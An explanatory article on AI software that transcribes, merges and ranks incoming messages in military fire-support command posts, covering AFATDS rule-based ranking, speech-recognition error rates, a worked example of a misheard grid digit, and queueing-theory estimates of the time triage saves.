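# AI triage of incoming messages in military fire support: design, reliability, human oversight and testing

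## What is the fire-support chain, and what messages pass through it?

Fire support is the delivery of artillery, rocket and air strikes at the request of other troops. The soldiers who need a strike usually cannot fire it themselves, and the crews who fire it usually cannot see the target, which may be tens of kilometers away, so the two groups rely on messages. These arrive by voice radio, data link and chat at command posts, where a small team has to read and check them and decide what to do. In a large battle, messages arrive faster than the team can read them. Armies have begun to try artificial intelligence (AI) software that transcribes the messages, sorts them and puts the urgent ones first.

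US forces describe their version of the system openly in training handouts, regulations, exercise reports and articles by serving officers. These documents are good evidence of how the system should run and where its users find it slow, but they contain no measurements of how well people or machines sort the messages.

### From the observer to the guns

Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, describes the usual sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). A sensor detects a target, a fires cell validates it, a fire direction center works out how to hit it, and the guns shoot. The sensor may be a radar or a drone, but it is often a forward observer, a soldier with a map, a radio and a view of the enemy.

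The observer reports where the target is and judges how close friendly troops are to it. According to *Call for Indirect Fire*, a U.S. Marine Corps handout for new officers, a standard compass is accurate to about 50 mils either way (a mil is 1/6400 of a circle). One mil spans one meter of width for every 1,000 meters of range, so at 3,000 meters a compass reading alone could put the target 150 meters to the left or right of its true position. Nobody further down the chain can see the target, so an observer's mistake tends to go uncorrected until data from another sensor conflicts with it or the first round lands in the wrong place.

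Requests for fire then go to the fires cell, the command-post team that receives, checks, ranks and clears them. An older U.S. Army manual, *Fire Support for Corps and Division Operations*, describes such a cell as a "central clearing house". The cell's staff check whether the target is real and still there, whether it is in a neighboring unit's area, and whether friendly troops are nearby. They compare the location with two lists, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat separately in their fire support doctrine: a no-strike list of places that forces may not attack, and a restricted list of targets that they may attack only within stated limits. They also check whether any aircraft will be in the way of the shells. The cell cannot settle this alone, because other headquarters control parts of the airspace and must agree. An airspace conflict can delay or change the mission.

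The fire direction center turns an approved request into orders for the guns or launchers. Its staff calculate the direction, elevation, propellant charge and fuze setting, and choose which unit will fire and how many rounds. They tell the observer these choices and any changes to the request, and the observer reads them back. The gun crews must then make sure the weapon's settings match the order.

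Real missions often skip or merge these steps. In the U.S. Marine Corps handout, the observer talks directly to the fire direction center, and no fires cell appears. But the observer's message is still "a request, not an order", according to the handout. Under the American arrangement, someone else always decides whether to grant the request, so requests can pile up waiting for a decision. British observers, by contrast, have traditionally been able to order fire from their own batteries.

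### The call for fire

The standard request is the call for fire. The observer sends its six elements in three short transmissions, and the fire direction center repeats each transmission back before the next begins. In this invented example, an observer with the call sign Granite 21 has found enemy mortars close to a friendly platoon.

| Transmission | Element | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
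| First | Observer identification | Says who is asking | "Anvil, this is Granite 21" |
| First | Warning order | Gives the type of mission | "Adjust fire" |
| Second | Target location | Says where to shoot | "Grid 512 834" |
| Third | Target description | Says what is there, what it is doing and how well protected it is | "Three mortars firing, in the open" |
| Third | Method of engagement | Warns of friendly troops, or asks for special ammunition | "Danger close" |
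| Third | Method of fire and control | Says when to shoot | "At my command" |

"Adjust fire" means the observer is unsure of the target's location. One gun fires one round at a time while the observer corrects the aim, and then the whole unit fires. The six-digit grid locates the target to within 100 meters. The observer says "danger close" to warn the fire direction center that the rounds are expected to land within 600 meters of friendly troops. The center's staff then take extra precautions, but the mission can still go ahead.

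The format is compact and regular, which should suit software, but two features are awkward. An observer who makes a mistake says "correction" and resends the whole transmission, so anyone reading the traffic later has to know that the second grid replaces the first. More important for triage, none of the six elements states how urgent the request is. Immediate suppression, a special type of mission, signals that troops are under fire and need help urgently, but otherwise the reader has to infer the urgency. In the example, the clues are "firing" and "danger close", and a transcript missing those three words would describe a much less urgent target.

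### What else comes in

Besides calls for fire, the staff receive many other messages, and weapons-locating radars are one large source of them. The US Army's main one, the Q-53, tracks incoming shells and almost immediately reports where they were fired from, which allows counterfire (fire aimed at enemy artillery that has been located). But the radar gives a position at a single moment. As the Lieber Institute article points out, it doesn't show what surrounds the enemy gun or whether the gun has since moved, so someone has to get that information from other sources.

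A radar detection also tends to generate more messages. Maher and McCaroll (2021), in *How the DIVARTY and Field Artillery Brigade Fights*, reviewed the Army's large computer-simulated exercises for division and corps headquarters. They report that 75% of radar detections came from beyond the fire support coordination line (a boundary on the map past which a division often needs the agreement of the headquarters above it), from across a unit boundary, or both. Those detections required detailed coordination with others before anyone could shoot. The simulated formations lost more than 20,000 soldiers on average to enemy long-range artillery. Maher and McCaroll list airspace and boundary clearance among the weaknesses that the simulated enemy exploited, but they also point to Russian equipment that outranges American guns and rockets, and to a shortage of artillery units, so the losses can't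 be blamed on slow message handling alone.

Reports of friendly troops' locations matter to all these checks. Staff keep them in AFATDS, the US software long used to process requests for fire, and also by hand. A contributor to the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2025) recommends regular drills in switching from the software to a paper map. Warnings about aircraft are becoming more common. The U.S. Army's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* expects each maneuver brigade to fly hundreds of drones soon, and these drones share the sky with shells and helicopters.

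Orders to cease fire may be the shortest and most urgent messages. Casualty reports give the place where wounded soldiers need collecting, and often lead to a helicopter flight that the fires cell must keep clear of its own shells. Staff also exchange chat messages throughout. Much of the chat concerns ammunition counts, meeting times and requests to repeat something, but a liaison officer may also use it to report that a patrol has gone further forward than planned.

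Sorting is hard because a later message can change how urgent an earlier one is. A patrol's position report is routine when the patrol sends it. If a call for fire on the same grid square arrives two minutes later, the position report becomes the most urgent message in the command post.

### Who decides what is urgent

Militaries ranked messages long before AI. The sender gave each message a label, called a precedence, and communications staff handled messages in order of precedence. The U.S. Army's *Record Communications and the Privacy Communications System* (1990), a regulation for written messages, sets out the four basic grades.

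| Precedence | Target time for delivery | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | As fast as possible, under 10 minutes | First contact with the enemy; diverting aircraft about to bomb a place that friendly troops now occupy |
| Immediate | 30 minutes | Reports of a counterattack; requests for additional support |
| Priority | 3 hours | Reports on positions where an attack is impending |
| Routine | 6 hours | Supply requests, personnel matters, periodic intelligence reports |

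These times run from when the sender's communications center accepts a message to when the recipient's center has it ready for delivery. They exclude later handling inside the headquarters, so a flash message could meet its target time and still go unread. The grades were used in the teleprinter era, and US federal telecommunications rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still list flash, immediate, priority and routine.

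The advantage of this method is that the sender knows things the message may leave out. But the sender also wants an answer, so someone under fire has every reason to choose the higher label, and they cannot see the other messages in the queue. Suppose that 10 messages in a batch of 100 are truly urgent, and that senders mark those 10 and 30 others as flash. Only one in four flash messages is then urgent, which makes the label much less useful.

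The 1990 regulation directed writers to use the lowest precedence possible and restricted who could send flash messages, the top grade. In commands within the continental United States, only commanders, their deputies, chiefs of staff and people with written authority could release one. These rules suggest that the U.S. Army expected senders to overstate urgency, but they don't show how often senders did. Such rules can also delay urgent messages in the field, where a soldier who has just met the enemy cannot wait for a chief of staff's approval.

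Senders can also grade a message too low in good faith. The patrol in the earlier example could not have known that its report would matter. The regulation makes a small allowance for the fact that urgency depends on the reader, since it lets a writer give one message two grades, a higher one for those who must act and a lower one for those who only need to know. A label fixed when the message is sent can do no more than that, but software that reads every message and compares new ones with old ones could in principle do better.

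### A budget of one or two minutes

Even the flash target of 10 minutes is far too slow for some fire missions. Ezekannagha's article for the Lieber Institute gives a scenario in which a radar detects an enemy weapon 50 kilometers from an American rocket launcher. The rocket needs about one minute to get there. That leaves, at best, another one to two minutes to validate the detection, clear the airspace, get approval and send the order before the enemy drives away. As a rule:

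*time to check and transmit + time of flight < time the enemy stays in place*

The enemy controls how long it stays in place, and physics largely determines the flight time, so a headquarters can hope to shorten only the checking and transmitting. If the enemy stays for three minutes and the rocket flies for one, two minutes remain for everything else. A detection that waits 30 seconds for someone to notice it uses up a quarter of that time, or half if only one minute remains.

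This is an officer's illustration, not a measured average, and the article says that no fixed time standard exists for counterfire. But the figures are consistent with what artillery officers say about their own survival. Gregory Tomlin, writing as assistant commandant of the US Army Field Artillery School, says in *The Future of Cannon Artillery* that howitzer crews have three to five minutes to move before enemy counterfire reaches them. Crews of the M777, a towed howitzer, take more than 25 minutes on average to set up, complete a mission and get a safe distance away.

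Unread messages are only one cause of delay. Tomlin warns that AFATDS's successor, the Artillery Execution Suite, could slow missions unless the Army also buys new radios, because operators would have to retype coordinates from one computer into another. Writers in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin complain of "time-consuming clearance procedures" for airspace, and would rather make crewed aircraft request permission before entering it, so that the guns could fire freely. Triage software addresses neither problem. It can shorten the wait before a person starts the checks, but not the checks themselves.

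Many messages face no such deadline, which is why sorting by urgency is useful. Staff take hours or days to plan strikes on enemy artillery that has not yet fired, and an ammunition report can usually wait until the evening.

### Ranking a message and approving a strike

Triage means sorting incoming messages by urgency so that people's limited attention goes to the most urgent first. The word comes from medicine, as do the names for its two errors. Under-triage is ranking an urgent message too low, so that it waits or is never read, and over-triage is ranking a routine message too high, so that it takes attention from urgent ones.

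Software that does this is a type of decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The US military's most widely used example in targeting, the Maven Smart System, produces a prioritized queue of targets for operators to validate. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person steps in. Artillery staffs used a version of the second arrangement well before AI. Higher headquarters listen in on the missions of the units below them, and if they say nothing, the mission goes ahead.

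After the software moves a call for fire to the top of the list, the fires cell still has to run its checks and may refuse the strike. In that sense a human remains in the loop. But the cell's approval does not cover the ranking, which the software produces before anyone looks at the list. A busy team may never reach the bottom half, so the ranking helps determine which strikes people consider and which they stop. For example, an officer can carefully examine the request at the top and approve it on the information in view, without knowing that a report of friendly troops at the same grid is 40 places further down.

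## How does software turn incoming messages into a ranked queue?

For more than 20 years, the US Army has had software, called AFATDS, that ranks requests for fire. It applies fixed rules, using priorities that commanders set before a battle. It needs each request as a filled-in digital form, but much of what reaches a fires cell is speech or chat. AI systems can transcribe the speech, then turn the transcripts and chat into data that a computer can sort. Most of the designs on public record leave the sorting to people.

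### Ranking by rule in AFATDS

Work on AFATDS began in 1989 and the system was first deployed in 1995, according to Demarest's *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software* (2023). *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) calls it one of the US military's first attempts to use AI on the battlefield, in the form of an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules written by people.

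The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Battalion* (2001) describes two sets of data that staff enter before an operation for the software's rules to use. The manual dates from when AFATDS was still replacing older programs, so current versions may differ in detail. The tactical database holds map boundaries, the guns' positions and ammunition, and the weather. The commander's criteria are settings based on what the commander wants, such as priority zones, types of target, the shells to use on them and the order in which to pick firing units. Brigade or battalion staff enter much of the general planning data and send it down, and each level below changes some of it.

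AFATDS then screens each request against those settings. It checks the mission against unit boundaries and the other map lines that limit where units may fire. It also ranks the mission by target value analysis, in which the staff decide beforehand how much each type of enemy target matters to the battle they expect. If they rank mortars above supply trucks, a request to hit mortars goes ahead of a request to hit trucks, other things being equal, even if the truck request came first. The program also recommends a weapon, a type of ammunition and a number of volleys.

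With the old precedence labels, the sender chose the grade, but under target value analysis the receiving side sets the priorities in advance for every request, which makes sense when artillery is scarce. The U.S. Army expected battalions to face "many more calls for fire than assets available", and wanted the commander or the commander's fire support coordinator to decide which missions would wait or go unfired. If they entered good criteria accurately, the computer could do much of the sorting.

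A request's priority also depends on who sent it. A battalion in direct support of a particular unit answers that unit's calls first, its own observers and radars second, and the higher artillery headquarters third. A battalion in general support of the whole force answers the headquarters first. Two battalions may therefore need to rank the same request differently, so ranking software must account for both who sent it and whom the battalion is supporting.

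The settings also go out of date. According to the manual, a change in the situation can make earlier guidance "inadequate or even dangerously wrong", for example when ammunition fails to arrive or the enemy brings up new equipment. Staff who work by hand are less likely to overlook this, because they have to think about the guidance each time they apply it. A computer keeps applying the old guidance to every request, so one outdated setting can rank a whole class of targets too high or too low. Keeping the data current takes work, and an article in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin lists building a comprehensive database among the tasks that Army units commonly struggle with.

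### Which missions stop for a person

AFATDS can pass a mission from one command post to the next without human action. Commanders set intervention rules that determine which missions stop for review. Tight control suits situations where ammunition is low or the rules of engagement are restrictive. Under it, most missions stop at every command post on the route, or at least at the brigade's fire support element and the battalion's fire direction center. Only critical missions the commander has designated in advance go straight through.

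Under loose control, commanders relax the rules so that most missions run without stopping. This is faster, but the battalion has to watch its ammunition more closely, and the guns may have to move sooner after firing so many rounds from one place. For the fastest missions, a battalion can set up a quickfire channel, which is a direct link between two units, such as a radar and a firing unit. The command posts that the channel bypasses should still get a notice of each mission.

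The same software can therefore hold one mission for human review and let the next pass without it. The manual describes AFATDS as designed to plan and execute automatically, and adds that "human intervention is not usually recommended". A fire direction officer could approve a mission either by reviewing it or through standards set earlier. Approval through standards covers a category of targets, so nobody at that command post looks at the individual request. An observer has usually seen the target and a crew still fires the gun, but neither can see the queue.

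### Why the rules need a form

A rule that ranks mortars ahead of trucks works only if the target type is in the field the software reads. Observers with digital devices enter it by filling in a form. When a request comes by voice, somebody has to type it into the form.

The U.S. Army told battalions to work digitally as much as possible but expected them to use voice too, especially for unplanned, immediate requests and when communications were poor. If a battalion loses its data links, its voice channels may quickly become overloaded. Voice traffic, which AFATDS can't read by itself, therefore tends to grow when the battle is going badly.

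Callers with no artillery training are even harder to handle, and they are often under fire. A truck driver in an ambush might say "they're hitting us from the tree line past the bridge", which contains no grid, target type or call sign. In 2001, the Army's solution was for battalions to pick soldiers who communicated well, were patient and could stay calm, and have them practice these calls in major exercises. AFATDS can rank the driver's request only after the soldier who answers the radio works out which bridge the driver means and enters the location.

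Target value analysis also doesn't help rank messages that aren't about targets. A chat message about a patrol's position has no target value, however urgent it is.

### What the Artillery Execution Suite changes

The Army is replacing AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) mainly to address other complaints. Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) describes the old system as error-prone and its users as accustomed to working around its problems. It is also slow to update because it is a single large program, according to the U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade*. DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system* reports a plan to split it into three versions, one for fire support, one for tactical fire direction (whether and how to attack a target) and one for technical fire direction (the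 settings for the guns).

The other aim is to share data. Col. Matt Paul, the Army project manager whom Demarest quotes, said that AFATDS offered a robust capability but "was not built for how we have to share data in the future". AXS is a module of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's program to put command-post applications on shared data. Shared data could matter a good deal for triage, because software can compare a new request with an earlier patrol report only if it can read both.

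With AXS, someone still has to decide how to rank incoming messages, such as whether a report of mortars should come before a report of trucks. Its modern interface also doesn't convert radio calls into forms.

AXS will essentially have replaced AFATDS by 2030, according to DVIDS's *Artillery Execution Suite streamlines flow of data for the modern battlefield* (2024). The U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* reports that in May 2025 AXS sent its first end-to-end mission to a launcher at Fort Bragg, in a practice run without a live rocket. That September, the 4th Infantry Division was moving all its fires work to AXS, according to the U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future*. But in December 2025 the Army was still paying for AFATDS upgrades under a $15.4 million contract.

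### From a radio call to usable data

Software has to rank free-form messages in several steps, each using the output of the one before. An example is the call from Granite 21, the invented observer who reported three mortars firing in the open at grid 512 834, danger close to a friendly platoon.

The first step is to turn speech into text. Military radio is hard to transcribe because it is full of static, clipped words, digits and call signs. The Australian Army faced this problem when it developed a prototype with Microsoft and tested it with its 3rd Brigade in Townsville. According to iTnews' *Australian Army runs AI over combat radio comms*, the team needed "significant customisation" to take in, clean and filter the audio. The prototype transcribed radio traffic, picked out details such as sender and recipient, extracted meaning from the text and made the transcripts searchable. Brigadier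 Ian Langford, who directed the army's future land warfare branch, called the prototype an "important step towards the creation of a decision support engine".

The article mentions no ranking and gives no accuracy figures. Search helps an officer who already suspects something is wrong at the bridge and wants every mention of it, but is much less useful to one who has no reason to look.

The software next identifies the sender. In "Anvil, this is Granite 21", Anvil is the recipient and Granite 21 is the caller, and the software has to look up which unit Granite 21 belongs to. Units change their call signs on a schedule, so a day-old list may point to the wrong unit, and the request may then get the wrong priority even if the transcript is correct.

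The software then extracts the fields that describe what the target is, where it is and what it is doing. The best public measurements of this step come from Radiobot-CFF, a University of Southern California training system that played the fire direction center in spoken calls for fire. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Radiobots*, the aim was to cut costs, because having a person play every radio operator takes too many staff per student.

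*Evaluation of a Spoken Dialogue System for Virtual Reality Call for Fire* (Robinson, Roque and colleagues, 2006) describes a test of the system with soldiers at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. From a mock Middle Eastern apartment, trainees viewed a projected city through modified binoculars and radioed their requests for fire. A speech recognizer turned each transmission into text. A second program, trained on 1,800 hand-labeled transmissions, labeled each word's role using 19 kinds of move (such as identifying oneself) and 22 kinds of detail (such as the method of fire). A third program tracked the conversation and decided when to send the mission to a simulator, and a fourth composed the spoken reply.

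The speech recognizer made about one mistake for every ten words spoken (a word error rate of 9.7%, counting wrong, missing and added words). On transcripts that people had corrected, the labeling program had an F-score of 0.98, a measure that combines missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect. On the recognizer's own transcripts, its score for the details fell to 0.93. The labeling program was the same, so the drop came from speech recognition errors.

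Robinson and colleagues compared three arrangements:

| Who handled the call | Fires sent to the requested place | Missions completed | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 100% | 100% | 106.2 seconds |
| Radiobot-CFF, with an operator checking | 97.4% | 97.5% | 139.4 seconds |
| Radiobot-CFF alone | 91.5% | 85.5% | 104.3 seconds |

The samples were small. With an operator checking, there were 39 fires, so 97.4% means that one went to the wrong place. Most of the unfinished missions came from faults in the links between the programs, and the developers later fixed many of these. Most of the wrong locations occurred because the recognizer misheard a digit of the grid or added an adjustment that the soldier hadn't asked for.

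The operator's check caught mistakes, but missions that included it took an average of 33 seconds longer than missions people handled without the software. That delay is a large part of the one or two minutes available in the radar scenario described earlier. Without the check, this version of the software was only about two seconds faster than a person.

Radiobot-CFF did not rank messages, because it handled one team of observers at a time. The researchers thought that one instructor might use it to run several teams at once, but they hadn't tried this. Its error rates are also 20 years old, and current speech models need to be measured separately. But a mistake in the first step can still pass into later ones, as it did in Radiobot-CFF.

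During Exercise Forging Sabre in Idaho, Singapore's army tried language processing on ARTEMIS, the Army Tactical Engagement and Information System. Shephard Media's *Singapore Army tests AI in tactical and command post C2 systems* describes software that would turn radio calls into text and might then plot targets and call for fire automatically. Soldiers traditionally plot these targets by hand, which can also introduce errors. Plotting targets does not rank them, so if 30 new ones appeared on the map, staff would still have to decide which to handle first.

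### Merging, scoring and showing the result

Several people often report the same target, so the software next has to recognize duplicates. The Army's 2001 flow chart for fire missions already included this task. Formatted requests are fairly simple to compare by type, place and time. Free-form reports are harder because one observer may write "three mortars" and another "tubes by the farm" for the same target.

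Any merging rule also needs limits on distance and time. Suppose the software merges reports of mortars that are within 500 meters and five minutes of each other. A radar detection of mortar fire at grid 513 835 is about 140 meters from Granite 21's target, so the two become a single entry with two sources. If the limits are too wide, the software will merge two separate mortar positions and the second will drop off the list, while very narrow limits will fill the list with duplicates. The first mistake is worse, because people can recognize a duplicate but can't see an entry that the software has removed.

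Sorting messages counts as triage only when they are scored by urgency, and little public detail is available on how AI systems do this in fire support. AFATDS scores fire missions against the commander's guidance. The Australian and Californian accounts contain no equivalent step.

The closest example comes from air transport. The US Air Force's 618th Air Operations Center plans flights around the world, and its controllers, pilots and crews exchange hundreds of chat messages a day. *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning* (MIT, 2025) describes tools that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory is developing for the center. One tool groups chats into trending topics, such as crew members who lack visas for Congo, and shows the number of related chats, a summary and links to the original messages for each topic. Col. Joseph Monaco, the center's director of strategy, said the tool could show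 staff where to focus.

Flagging trending topics is a form of prioritizing, but a topic can trend just because many people are discussing it. In the air operations center, heavy discussion may be a reasonable sign of trouble, since a visa problem that delays a flight will bother a lot of people. In a fires cell, one message that a patrol is in the wrong place matters more than thirty about a meeting time, and software that sorted by volume would tend to bury it.

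Routing determines who sees a message. Lincoln Laboratory is working on a tool that would add people to chats relevant to their expertise. The US Army has a similar idea for fires. In *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023), Col. Rory Crooks argues that each level of command has its own mission and needs only a small part of the available data. Routing gives people less to read, but it also adds a way to miss a message, because the software can send it to the wrong people. For example, it might send the patrol's position report only to the patrol's own battalion when the people about to fire on that grid square are in a different headquarters.

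The last step is display. In the 25th Infantry Division's NGC2 prototype, soldiers gave voice commands to software from the company Raft, which automated tasks and combined high-definition video with live drone locations. In an announcement carried by I-Connect007, the companies involved say this cut the time between spotting a target and clearing the airspace, but they give no figure. A soldier at the command post tells this software what to do, whereas Radiobot-CFF interprets calls from the field. The announcement describes no ranking of incoming messages. The division has also connected an AI-aided data platform to AXS, and its observers have used hand-held devices to pull data from sensors, according to the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific*. Data from such devices reaches the command post without speech recognition.

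### What one wrong digit does

Suppose a fires cell has a complete pipeline with a simple scoring rule, again invented. A message gets 40 points if it reports mortars or guns that are firing, 25 if the target is in the commander's priority zone, 20 if a second source confirms it, and 15 if it contains the words "danger close". Granite 21's call meets all four criteria and scores 100. If static causes the software to write the grid as 512 884 instead of 512 834, the target's recorded position shifts five kilometers north, out of the priority zone.

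| Step | Correct transcript | One wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | "Grid 512 834" | "Grid 512 884" |
| Sender | Granite 21 | Granite 21 |
| Other fields | Three mortars, firing, danger close | Three mortars, firing, danger close |
| Merging | Joined with the radar detection | Left separate, with no second source |
| Score | 40 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 100 | 40 + 15 = 55 |
| Place in the queue | 1st | 7th |

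In this example, five other messages score 90, 80, 75, 70 and 60, and the rest score below 50. With the wrong digit, the radar detection stays in the queue as a separate entry. It scores 65 (40 for the firing and 25 for the zone) and takes 5th place. If the staff need a minute for each message, Granite 21's call waits six minutes instead of going first.

Separating the observer's warning from the radar detection may do more harm than the delay. When the staff reach the radar detection, they see enemy mortars at the right location, with nothing about friendly troops. The observer's warning is two places further down the queue, attached to an empty field five kilometers away. The staff should still find the platoon when they check friendly positions, if those positions are up to date. But they will be assessing the target without the only message from someone who could see both the mortars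 and the platoon.

Every step after the first worked correctly here. The merging program kept two reports separate because they were five kilometers apart, and the scoring program added the points correctly. An engineer who tested those programs separately would find nothing wrong.

The software could be designed to catch this error. A danger-close call implies that friendly troops are near the target, so if the software has no record of a friendly unit near the grid, either the grid or the unit's recorded position is wrong, and a person should check. The software could also compare the digits in the original call with those in the fire direction center's read-back. Neither check is certain to work. Radiobot-CFF read back what it had understood to the soldiers, and some wrong digits still got through.

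A simpler fix is to put every danger-close call at the top of the queue, whatever its score. This would move Granite 21's call to the top, as long as the words "danger close" appeared in the transcript.

### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

Methods for scoring messages differ most in how well they handle free text and in whether people can trace a ranking to its cause.

Fixed rules are the easiest to trace. An officer can see exactly why a request is in 40th place, for example because its target type has a low value and its grid is outside the priority zone, and can also see when those settings were last changed. The same request under the same settings always gets the same score. Rules handle free text poorly. A designer can add a list of alarming phrases, but a search for "taking fire" will also flag "no longer taking fire" and will miss "they're hitting us".

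A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labeled. Radiobot-CFF's word-labeling program was one, though its labels marked each word's role, not its urgency. Such a program can handle a phrase that no rule covers if the phrase is similar enough to the examples. A classifier for urgency would need a large set of messages labeled with the right urgency, and it isn't obvious where those labels would come from. The easiest option is to use past practice and label as "urgent" whatever the staff dealt with first. But if the staff used to overlook position reports, the classifier would learn to rank them low.

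A classifier's rankings are also harder to challenge. For a simple classifier, an engineer can list the words that raised or lowered a message's score, but that list doesn't connect the ranking to the commander's decisions. If the commander changes priorities, somebody has to retrain the classifier or add rules on top of it.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are much better suited to free text. Staff can give a model the commander's guidance in ordinary sentences and change it by editing them. A model can often identify "they're hitting us from the tree line past the bridge" as an urgent request from people in contact with the enemy. Given the patrol's position report, it may also detect that the patrol is near the same bridge, without a rule for that combination. Measurements are needed to show how often current models get this right on noisy military messages.

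Language models are weakest on traceability. A model will readily write a reason for its ranking, but even a good reason is generated text and may not match how the model produced the score. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, so an investigator who reruns the message with slightly different guidance may get a different queue.

A natural compromise is to have a language model fill in the form and fixed rules do the ranking. Staff can then check each field against the recording or the original chat, much as readers of Lincoln Laboratory's summaries can follow links to the source messages. In Granite 21's call, the wrong grid would appear beside the sentence it came from. When the commander's priorities change, staff can update a setting, as they do in AFATDS.

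This seems a better design for fires than letting a model rank messages directly, mainly because people can find out what went wrong. But it brings back a limitation of the old system, because the rules can use only information that the form has a field for. If Granite 21 adds that a bus full of civilians has stopped beside the mortars, and the form has no field for civilians, the call still goes to the top of the queue with 100 points.

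## When does ranking messages save time, and what does a mistake cost?

Moving one message up a ranked list makes the messages it passes wait longer, so the time saved depends on how busy the staff are and how often the software moves up the wrong message. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the effects of both. This section relies on that theory and on measurements from a hospital because public data on waiting times in a fires cell are lacking.

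### Waiting without a ranking

Suppose one operator handles messages in the order they arrive. Messages arrive at random, 0.8 a minute on average, and each takes an average of one minute to handle. Handling times are exponentially distributed, so most are short, a few are long, and a message the operator has already started will take another minute on average, however long it has taken so far.

This operator is busy 80% of the time and can keep up, but messages still wait because they arrive in bunches. A new message first waits for the operator to finish the current one, which takes 0.8 minutes on average (an 80% chance that the operator is busy, times one minute). It then waits for the messages already in line. If the average wait is *W* minutes, an average of 0.8 × *W* messages are in line, and each takes a minute. So *W* = 0.8 + 0.8*W*, which gives an average wait of 4 minutes.

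In general, the average wait is the time needed to finish the message in hand, divided by the share of the operator's time that is free:

*W = R / (1 − L)*

*R* is the average time to finish the message in hand, and *L* is the load, the share of time the operator is busy. At 0.95 messages a minute, *R* is 0.95 minutes and the operator is free 5% of the time, so the wait is 0.95/0.05 = 19 minutes. A 19% rise in traffic makes the wait almost five times as long.

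### Adding priorities

Alan Cobham, of the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, worked out what priorities do to these waits in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954). His example was urgent messages going ahead of routine ones on a crowded communication channel. With two classes, where *F* is the load from the higher class alone, the formulas are:

*higher class: W = R / (1 − F)*

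*lower class: W = R / ((1 − F)(1 − L))*

A message in the higher class waits only for the message being handled and for others of its own class. A message in the lower class waits for everything ahead of it and for any higher-class messages that arrive while it waits. With more than two classes, the first bracket includes the load from all classes above the message's own, and the second also includes the load from its own class.

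If 10% of messages are urgent and the ranking is perfect, *F* is 0.08. Urgent messages then wait 0.87 minutes and routine ones 4.35. This is a very good trade, because each urgent message waits over three minutes less and each routine one about 20 seconds more.

*Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) shows that the same formula works when an error-prone classifier assigns the classes, provided the loads are calculated for the predicted classes. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. It flags 18% of all messages, so *F* is 0.144. Flagged messages wait 0.93 minutes and unflagged ones wait 4.67 minutes.

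An urgent message that the classifier misses waits with the unflagged messages for 4.67 minutes, 40 seconds longer than it would without triage. The table repeats the calculation for a quiet period and a very busy one.

| Average wait in minutes | 0.3 messages a minute | 0.8 a minute | 0.95 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 0.43 | 4.00 | 19.0 |
| Perfect ranking, urgent | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
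| Perfect ranking, routine | 0.44 | 4.35 | 21.0 |
| Classifier, flagged | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| Classifier, unflagged (including missed urgent) | 0.45 | 4.67 | 22.9 |
| Classifier, average over all urgent | 0.33 | 1.31 | 3.32 |

The last row uses a formula from *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). It weights the wait for flagged messages by the share of urgent cases caught, and the wait for unflagged messages by the share missed. In the quiet period, triage saves an urgent message about six seconds on average. In the busiest period, it saves almost 16 minutes, but an urgent message that it misses waits nearly four minutes longer than it would have without triage. Both the average time saved and the extra delay for missed messages grow with load.

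At 0.8 messages a minute, the classifier misses an urgent message about once every two hours. Triage still has a large net benefit on average, but software tends to miss the same kinds of message repeatedly, so the same senders can be delayed again and again. For example, an ambushed truck driver with no artillery training might have every message delayed.

Most of a flagged message's wait is the 0.8 minutes the operator spends finishing the current message. If flagged messages could interrupt the operator, they would wait only about 10 seconds, and unflagged ones would wait 4.84 minutes, counting interruptions. Whether interrupting is wise depends on what the operator is doing, because stopping partway through a check for friendly troops is also risky.

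The formulas for the lower class and for the unranked queue stop working once messages arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Cobham originally claimed otherwise, but corrected the mistake in a 1955 letter to the editor. At 1.2 messages a minute, the backlog grows by about 12 messages an hour, however they are ranked. Flagged messages would still wait only about 1.3 minutes. An unflagged message arriving an hour into the surge would wait roughly 15 minutes, compared with 12 without ranking, and later ones would wait even longer until the traffic eased. Triage is most valuable in these conditions, but an urgent message that it fails to flag is also most likely to go unread until it is too late.

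### A test in a hospital

Radiology departments already use this kind of queue. Software flags scans that seem to show an emergency, and a radiologist reads those first. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans at one academic medical center, before and after it installed software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The software reportedly caught 90.6% of clots and wrongly flagged 10.1% of scans without clots, which is close to the accuracy of the classifier in the example.

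During working hours, the average time to a first report on a scan with a clot fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7 (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 5.9 to 38.6 minutes). On nights, weekends and holidays, when scans arrived more slowly, the saving was 2.8 minutes and was not statistically significant. A queueing model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times.

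This supports the theory's main prediction, that triage saves time mostly when people are busy. The numerical match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records did not show how many radiologists were available and the researchers had to assume a number. The department typically had three or four. The model fitted well with three, but with four it predicted almost no saving during working hours. Adding one person to a fires cell on a busy night might likewise remove most of the need for ranking.

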